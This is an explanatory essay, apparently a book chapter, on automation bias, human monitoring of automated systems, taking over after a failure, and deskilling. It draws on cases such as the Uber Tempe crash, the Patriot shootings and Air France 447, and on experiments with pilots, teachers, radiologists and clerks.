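The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, was on its second lap of an established route, and was travelling at 45 mph. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down at a phone near the bottom of the centre console. Vasquez looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

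At 45 mph, a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. With hard braking it could have stopped in about 30 metres, so a driver would have had roughly four seconds to start braking and still avoid her. A person might not have seen her in the dark as early as the sensors did, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Vasquez was partly responsible. The phone was not a competing task that came with the job, like the joystick in the flight simulator, and Vasquez had put it there at the start of the trip. Still, the investigators called the long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so Uber could have expected it from some operator.

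Uber relied on that one person's attention to prevent a crash. The company had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's software would not brake hard to reduce the force of a crash it could no longer prevent, and the driver was expected to handle the emergency. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), which cites Bloomberg. A colleague in the passenger seat might well have noticed the driver looking at a phone. A camera was recording the driver's face, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings.

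The NTSB ranked the driver's inattention above Uber's failures, which it listed as contributing factors along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. To prevent the next crash, though, it makes more sense to start with Uber. Replacing Vasquez would have put another person in the same seat with the same long stretches of nothing to do, while reconnecting the Volvo's automatic braking would have helped whoever sat there. Uber made the Volvo's safety systems available again after the crash.

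### What helps

There is little evidence that telling people to stay alert works. The participants who caught only a third of the failures already knew that the machine was imperfect and that catching its errors was their job. Parasuraman and Manzey found that longer experience doesn't help much either.

Training works better when people see the machine fail. In an experiment by Bahner and colleagues, people who saw an automated aid give a wrong diagnosis during training later checked more of its diagnoses than people who had only been told it could be wrong, but they still checked less than they needed to. The experiment had 24 participants and didn't test how long the benefit would last, so organisations that use this kind of training should probably repeat it.

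Laboratory experiments give reasonable support for handing some of the work back to people. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that their ten-minute spell of manual work helped whether it came at a fixed time or in response to poor monitoring. Frequent handovers needn't be disruptive. In another of the 1992 experiments, people who switched between manual and automatic control every ten minutes performed no worse after taking a task back, although each group had only six members. But nobody knows whether ten minutes a day would be enough in a job that lasts years.

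Variable reliability had the largest effect, but nobody would make a machine less consistent on purpose. An organisation can get some of the benefit by planting errors instead. Many airports insert images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags, so that staff find something now and then and learn at once when they have missed one. Experiments on searching for rare targets suggest that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduce misses for a while afterwards. People also raise more false alarms. The benefits office would have to make sure that no planted refusal reached a claimant.

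People monitor much better when they have no other work, but dedicated monitoring is expensive and, because of the vigilance decrement, suits short shifts with frequent changes of staff. Cameras that detect when a driver looks away are cheaper, and would have caught the driver doing so in Tempe if they had sounded an alarm. They can't detect whether a driver who is facing the road is thinking about it, and they would have been useless on the bridge of the *Royal Majesty*, where the officers were looking at their instruments.

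The most dependable measure is to reduce the need for vigilance by adding a second device that fails for different reasons. Automatic emergency braking does this for drivers. On the ship, a continuous comparison of GPS with Loran-C could have set off an alarm when the two disagreed. In the benefits office, a simple program could compare the income in each refusal with the claimant's tax record and hold the letter if they don't match. People may come to rely on the second device too, so somebody has to test it regularly, but tests can be scheduled and don't depend on anyone noticing a rare event.

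## Why people accept wrong advice from a machine

Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or trusting its lack of warning, despite other available evidence. Some people barely look for that evidence, like the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, whose GPS was wrong. Others have it in front of them and still do what the machine recommends.

Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine flagged nothing, although other evidence called for action. For example, the benefits office's software fails to flag a crudely forged payslip, and the clerk pays the claim. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when the clerk refuses a valid claim because the software recommended refusal.

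### Gauges that were always right

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on both kinds of error in 1999. Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone.

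Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the six events that the aid didn't announce | 41% | 3% |
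| Followed the six wrong instructions | 65% | – |
| Responded correctly to the other 88 events | 94% | 82% |
| Responded correctly to all 100 events | 89% | 84% |

The aid caused mistakes that people without it hardly ever made, but it prevented more mistakes than it caused. Whether it was worth having would depend on how dangerous the new mistakes were.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Those who felt the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the task tended to make more errors of both kinds.

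In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, the warning system showed airline pilots a message about an engine fire that didn't exist. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all of them shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them before the flight that they could check five other indicators of fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

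The pilots themselves didn't see the shutdown as defensible, though a pilot could argue that an airliner can fly with one engine off and that a real fire could destroy the plane. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. An investigator who asks a pilot or a clerk whether they checked may therefore get an honest but wrong answer.

In an earlier experiment with a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist included an instruction to shut down the engine that was *not* burning. Three-quarters of the crews using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a paper checklist.

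### Not looking, and looking but following anyway

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. People show weak bias when they follow the machine without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence, and strong bias when they follow it even after seeing that evidence. For example, a clerk who accepts a recommended refusal without opening the claimant's payslip shows weak bias. A clerk who opens the payslip, sees that the income is under the limit and refuses the claim anyway shows strong bias.

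The two probably have different causes. Checking takes effort, which people like to save. Some people also believe that computers make better decisions than they do. In one of Skitka's studies, where checking took work, that belief was only weakly related to whether people followed wrong advice. In earlier studies, where all the relevant information was easy to see, it strongly predicted whether they would.

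The distinction matters for blame. Jovchevski and colleagues treat weak bias as something close to negligence, because a person whose job is to check should have looked. In strong bias, the person did look, but treated the machine as the higher authority and gave up the judgement they were there to exercise. An employer needs to make checking quicker and expect people to do it to prevent weak bias, and make it acceptable to disagree with the machine to prevent strong bias.

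Neither label applies unless the person could reasonably have obtained the evidence and recognised the conflict. On this account, the night doctor with twenty seconds for each drug order isn't biased, and the hospital is to blame. The same goes for people who defer because their institution punishes dissent. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of doctors who prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs. These doctors may be flagged as "overprescribers" and could even lose their licence.

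Jovchevski and colleagues describe a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on too few people with irregular incomes, but accepts its result for just such a person. The officer trusts the system too much, however unsure they feel. The example is a reply to sceptics, who doubt that strong bias exists because it is sensible for an unsure person to defer to a good adviser.

Jovchevski and colleagues' main experimental example is less convincing. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, alone and with an AI. In 67 of 560 estimates, the pathologists replaced their own figure with the AI's. This made 29 estimates better and 38 worse, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong bias. But a pathologist can't know beforehand which changes will turn out badly, so a fair test has to count all 67, and a split of 38 to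 29 could easily be due to chance.

A game run by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024 is better evidence. Players first judged from a partner's record how likely the partner was to cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

### The Patriot shootings

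During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the shootings as an example of automation bias, because the operators accepted the system's classification of the targets although they had noticed some of its displays were wrong.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence found in its 2004 accident summary that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic query to check whether it was friendly but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the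 crew had less information than other units. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile.

The Tornado case is a doubtful example of automation bias. The crew may have had reasons to distrust the system in general, but the main evidence they could get about this target was the missing reply, which was consistent with the software's classification. Waiting would have been the right choice only if the target was not an incoming missile that could kill them.

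The Army had more time to think, and by the time of the second shooting commanders had ten days' warning that Patriot could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. In 2005 a Defense Science Board task force counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the war and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. If the software mistook only one flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would raise about eight false alarms, almost as many as there were real attacks. The task force found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic, which suited the heavy missile attacks its designers had expected, and recommended giving operators more control. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also uses Patriot to illustrate how an organisation can create automation bias.

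### Teachers and a harsh grade

Most of the classic experiments used students or small groups of pilots. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, all marked as correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had, then asked them all what grade the work deserved.

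When the grade of 5 was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the 5. If they thought an AI had given it, their grades were 1.59 points away, which is 0.20 points, or 14%, further from the fair grade. Adjusting for subject, county and teachers' characteristics, such as age, education and experience, increased the difference to 0.30 points, or 22%.

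When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

Most of the error occurred even without the AI label. The suggested grade of 5 was three points away from the fair grade, and teachers who were correcting a colleague left nearly half of that gap in place. The AI label raised this to slightly over half. Goulas and colleagues made the fair grade easy to work out so that they could isolate the effect of the label. Teachers with a pile of real essays might rely on the suggested grade more or less than this.

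The teachers accepted the AI's wrong advice even though, on average, they were slightly unwilling to let an AI grade work and had ethical doubts about it. In *AI blind spot*, an interview published by Monash Business School, Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness for competence. The teachers' questionnaire answers fit that idea, but they filled in the questionnaire after grading and may have been justifying what they had just done.

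If the same thing happens in the benefits office, clerks will be worst at correcting the software when it refuses people who qualify, because a wrongful refusal looks rigorous and so seems less like a mistake than a wrongful payment does.

### Whether experience helps

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

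| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study compared radiologists' accuracy with wrong suggestions to their accuracy with correct ones, not to their accuracy working alone, so part of each drop in accuracy may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the harm from bad advice. A clinic would presumably stop using a product that was wrong 30% of the time. Still, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

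*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in brain scans. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but together the two studies suggest that expertise protects people partly, and more on some tasks than others.

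Experience with AI may have a less straightforward effect. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had about 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience with AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

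That curve might explain the surprising finding that the AI label had a clear effect on the Greek teachers who rated themselves as good with technology, but no detectable effect on the others. People can use AI tools confidently without knowing how the tools fail. But the differences between groups of teachers were uncertain, and Horowitz and Kahn tested the public, so neither study shows how a trained air-defence crew would behave.

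### When following wrong advice is sensible

These experiments mostly measure what people do when the machine is wrong, which can make a good policy of following its advice look bad. Suppose the clerk, working alone, gets 10% of claims wrong and the software gets 4% wrong. If their errors are independent and every decision is either to grant or refuse, they will disagree on 132 claims in 1,000, and the software will be right on 96 of those and the clerk on 36.

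A clerk who knows nothing else about those claims should follow the software every time, which cuts the errors from 100 to 40. That clerk will also follow the software on 36 claims that it gets wrong and they would have got right alone. A researcher who studied only those 36 claims would record a commission error rate of 100%.

People may follow machines too little on average. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their average performance, because they gave the predictions too little weight. Patient information that the AI didn't have did help them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found the same reluctance in an online fact-checking task and traced it mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement.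 But people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The same person can therefore underuse the AI overall and still fail to check claims it is confidently wrong about.

### Ignoring good advice

False alarms can lead people to underuse automation, through the "cry-wolf" effect, and so can visible mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) described "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make an error avoid it even though it does better than they do. This doesn't always happen. In experiments by Lee and Moray with a simulated juice-pasteurising plant, people who had assigned a subsystem to automatic or manual control rarely changed their minds, even after it failed.

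*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment in which students looked at about 200 photographs, each for three-quarters of a second, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They saw a computer's answer only after giving their own. At the end, some learned how many errors they and the computer had made. The students then chose whether their own answers or the computer's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Even among those who knew that the computer had done far better, 81% chose their own answers.

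### Trust that matches reliability

Lee and See proposed in 2004 that designers should aim for appropriate trust, rather than more or less trust. They define trust as the attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the machine can do, overtrust if it exceeds that, and distrust if it falls short.

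A clerk's trust should match the software's accuracy on each type of claim, not just on average. The office's software gets 1% of easy claims wrong and 16% of hard ones, or 4% overall. A clerk who expects it to be right 96% of the time on every claim is correct on average but trusts it too much on hard claims and too little on easy ones. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust varies with a system's ability, and "specificity" for how far that trust is tied to particular functions. An office can improve both by telling clerks the software's error rate for each type of claim.

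Making people's trust more accurate won't always change their behaviour. Lee and See distinguish how much people trust a machine from how much they rely on it. A clerk with two hundred files to process may rely on software they distrust. The students in Skitka's study followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability, so raising their estimate to the correct level would hardly have helped.

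### Which remedies work

*Training* had the clearest success. In a second experiment on the same simulator, Skitka told one group of students that they could check the aid's instructions and another that they must. A third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. The groups followed 64%, 55% and 43% of the wrong instructions, and only the third group's improvement was statistically significant. The training cut errors of commission by about a third but did not reduce errors of omission. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that blaming "over-reliance" makes training look like the obvious remedy, although some of these errors have causes that training doesn't address.

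Warnings have a mixed record. In Skitka's experiment, displaying the word "verify" beside every instruction made no difference. A review for sonographers, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, cites evidence that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even when told that the system was unreliable. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias. Its three experiments used invented diseases and tissue samples, so participants had no prior knowledge to check the AI's advice against, and the result may not apply to professionals.

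Adding a second person did not reduce errors of either kind in Skitka's experiment, and a related study with pilots found that the bias persisted in two-person crews. The second student in Skitka's experiment also had multiplication problems to do, so the experiment tested a busy colleague rather than a dedicated checker. Both students saw the aid's instructions, and an office might do better to give the second clerk the file without the software's recommendation.

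Accountability is difficult to impose. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots answerable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

*Explanations* can lead people to trust a machine more than they should. In a later study, Dzindolet and colleagues found that people trusted an aid more after being told why it might make mistakes, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. People seem to have treated the explanation as an excuse for the errors. A more useful explanation would help the clerk check a particular decision, for example by showing the payslip from which the software took its figure.

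*Committing to a view first* prevents the machine's answer from shaping the person's own, but it can turn overtrust into distrust. When Dzindolet's students saw the computer's answer before giving theirs, they misjudged 27% of the photographs it got wrong and 13% of those it got right, so following bad advice was the more common failure. In the other study, the students who chose their own answers over a better computer's had all committed to their answers first. Students judged photographs in one study and chose whose answers would count for a reward in the other, so the two results don't prove that answering first caused the change from overtrust to distrust.

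Having a clerk commit to an answer before seeing the software's is risky if the same clerk also settles any disagreement. The benefits office could instead pass the 132 disputed claims to a colleague who sees the evidence but isn't told which answer came from the clerk and which from the software. Those claims would include 36 of the software's 40 errors, if its errors and the clerk's are independent. A clerk would still have to decide all 1,000 claims from scratch, so the office might reserve this method for refusals that could make somebody lose their home.

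## Taking over when the machine fails

A clerk who rightly distrusts the software's answer still has to decide the claim without it. On an ordinary day that is one file, but if the software breaks down, the clerk has hundreds to decide and may not have decided a claim alone for years. Plant operators and pilots faced this problem long before office workers did, and Bainbridge explained in 1983 why automation tends to create it.

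### Bainbridge's argument

When designers automate everything they can, the operator's remaining job is to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that taking over depends on abilities people get from doing the work, which the machine now does.

Physical skill is one of the things an operator needs to take over from a machine. An experienced operator brings a chemical process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Such skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may have become a beginner again. After taking over, this operator can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. The process is also probably behaving abnormally by then, so controlling it takes more skill than usual.

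Operators also need to understand how the process works so they can devise a response to a fault nobody planned for. They build this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience. Some people at the time worried that automated plants depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

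Finally, operators need to know what the process is doing now. In manually controlled plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

Calling a supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because the supervisor is out of practice too. Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. To the managers this was disuse of the automation, but it must have kept the operators in practice.

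### Knowing what is going on

Bainbridge's operators gained situation awareness in that half-hour. Mica Endsley, an engineer who has studied situation awareness since the 1980s, divides it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. A driver, for example, might see brake lights, realise that traffic is stopping, and expect the car behind to come up fast.

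Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested whether automation reduces situation awareness. People did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then the system failed. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions without it. Their understanding of the situation had suffered more than their perception of basic facts. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness, which fits the trade-off between degrees of automation described earlier.

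Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people had stopped actively processing the information and were just receiving it. If so, a better display may not help much, because the clerk can have every document on the screen and still not have worked out what the case is about.

Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, distinguish detecting that a system has failed from understanding what state it is in. Understanding its state can be hard even when the system is working as instructed and there is no failure to detect. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg, possibly because the crew meant to set the autopilot to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but set it to 3,300 feet per minute, which is nearly four times as steep at a typical approach speed.

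### A time budget

A takeover can work only if

*noticing* + *understanding* + *deciding* + *acting* < *time until harm is unavoidable*

A driver's time to take over runs out well before the crash, because the car needs room to stop. Suppose a car with Level 3 automation, whose driver is allowed to read a book, is travelling at 70 mph (31 metres per second). It detects a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead and asks the driver to take over. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would stop the car in 70 metres. The driver therefore has 80 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, to look up, see the lorry, realise that it isn't moving, choose between braking and changing lane, and reach the pedal.

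| Time before the driver brakes | Distance covered by then | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 63 metres | The car stops 17 metres short |
| 3 seconds | 94 metres | It hits the lorry at about 31 mph |
| 5 seconds | 156 metres | It has already hit the lorry at 70 mph |

In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported that 26 drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control at 70 mph when nothing urgent was happening. In the earlier studies they reviewed, many of which tested urgent takeovers, the average was about 3 seconds. An average driver would therefore hit the lorry. To allow for the slowest driver, the car would have to alert the driver to take over nearly 900 metres before the lorry, much further ahead than car sensors can usually detect.

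Drivers who have taken the wheel may still not be fully in control. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed back control.

The car therefore has to brake by itself for a sudden obstacle, because even a conscientious driver can't be relied on to take over in time. The car can reasonably ask the driver to take over for events it can predict from a map, such as the end of the motorway, because it can ask a minute ahead. With Level 2 automation there may be no request, since the system often doesn't detect its own failures, so the driver has to notice them as well as take over.

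### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were flying through cloud at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot then disconnected, followed by the automatic throttle.

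| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes the controls and soon raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other says that they have lost the speeds |
| About 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is right again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins |
| About 97 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

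The emergency was mild at first. In the control mode that remained, the aircraft would have stayed practically level without any push or pull on the stick, though keeping the wings level took moderate corrections. Instead, the co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. The other co-pilot noticed and told him several times to descend, but he didn't correct the climb enough. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot applied full thrust and kept raising it.

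The crew made serious errors. Neither co-pilot carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, though both had practised it in a simulator within the previous year, and nobody in the cockpit ever identified the stall. But the aircraft also gave them misleading signals.

The pilots received no message that the airspeed readings had failed. The warning screen listed consequences of the failure, such as the loss of the automatic throttle, in an order that kept changing. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering, vanished and came back several times, which may have made it seem trustworthy when it reappeared. At times the bars indicated that the co-pilot should raise the nose.

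The stall warning was worse. It sounded for 54 seconds and then stopped, because the measured speed had dropped so low that the computers rejected the data the warning depended on. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. Anyone who judged their actions by the alarm would have wrongly concluded that raising the nose helped and lowering it did harm.

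BEA found that crews in earlier incidents with faulty airspeed readings had also tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false. It concluded that, like this crew, other crews might well fail to react to the first warnings. The captain returned a minute and a half into the emergency without knowing how it had begun. By then, perhaps only a crew that understood the situation well could have saved the aircraft.

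These pilots had probably had little chance to learn the skill that people often say they had lost. Airliners cruise on autopilot, so pilots hardly ever fly by hand at high altitude. The co-pilots had practised approaching a stall in simulators, but at low altitude and when they were expecting it. The one at the controls had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but had made only 16 landings. An internal Air France review after other accidents and incidents had found that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly.

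### Whether pilots and doctors lose their skills

Deskilling means losing a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. Bainbridge expected it to affect both physical skills and thinking, but the two may not fade equally fast. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. But Haslbeck and Hoermann found in 2016 that pilots with less recent practice flew a manual approach less accurately.

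The best-known evidence on doctors comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Doctors at four Polish centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI was on for some days and off for others. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

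That rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged over 27 years of experience. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But the study was observational, so something else may have changed when the centres introduced the AI. In January 2022, Poland suspended its national screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* raises the possibility that busier doctors paid less attention to each examination. The researchers couldn't check this because they had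 no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking.

The results with AI are puzzling too. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points, yet these doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, slightly less often than before it arrived. This could be due to chance, deskilling that also affected their work with AI, or the new patients having fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that the earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit because using it had already made their doctors worse at working without it.

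Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors seem unlikely to have lost their skill. They did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first, and few people would lose a skill they had held for 27 years after so small a drop in practice. A change of habit is more plausible. An earlier eye-tracking study found that people's eyes moved around the image less when they had AI, and they might carry this habit over to days without it. A habit may be quicker to correct than a lost skill.

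Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, offer a more favourable interpretation, that doctors may redirect their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They think this is harmful only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study didn't measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. In a reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for proper trials.

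The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in this study. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, draws a more reassuring conclusion from a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues. Deskilling among doctors is a reasonable worry, but so far it is supported by only one suggestive study.

Evidence from offices is older. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When their employer took the system away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system didn't use AI, but neither would most of the software that could erode a benefits clerk's skills.

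### Learning a skill with AI help

*AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes losing a skill from never having the chance to build it. The evidence for the second problem is better, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to do a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. According to Scientific American, the gap was especially large on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill needed to check an AI's work. The trial covered only one short task, so it can't show whether those who used the assistant would have caught up with more experience.

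How an AI helps people may matter as much as whether it helps them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils who were practising mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A third group used a version that gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the answers. They did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as pupils who had practised without AI.

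A new clerk in the benefits office could have the same experience as the first group. With the software's help, the clerk's decisions look good from the first week, so the team leader has no reason to suspect that the clerk can't yet decide a claim alone. The office could have new clerks work through old claims unaided before they get the software, which would also show the team leader what each of them can do.

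### When a lost skill doesn't matter

The New York Times reports that Robert Wachter, who chairs a university department of medicine, responded to the Polish study by asking "So what?" The question is fair. Few people can now work a lift by hand, and nobody minds, because a lift that fails stops and stays where it is until an engineer comes.

Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes a surgeon, Nabil Chehade, who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix the problem if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. This is one surgeon's recollection, and it leaves out the years in between, when patients with complications presumably still needed a surgeon who could open the abdomen.

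In an interview reposted by the health forum HIFA, the researcher Charlotte Blease argues that some deskilling is inevitable and not necessarily bad if AI becomes consistently better at a technical task. She is right about doing the task itself, but an organisation may also want people to check the machine, explain its decisions to a patient or a court, or notice that conditions have changed, and they may need some of the same skill for that. For example, if a hospital lets doctors forget how to find adenomas, it can't count on them to spot the ones the AI misses.

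A skill is therefore safe to lose when nobody has to take over from the machine *or* judge its work. Whether someone has to take over depends on what happens when the machine stops. High average accuracy doesn't remove that need, because even a perfect diagnostic system is no use in a power cut.

### Practising without the machine

If people do need the skill, the obvious remedy is to make them use it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. A hospital that measures only assisted work won't see unaided skill declining. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills.

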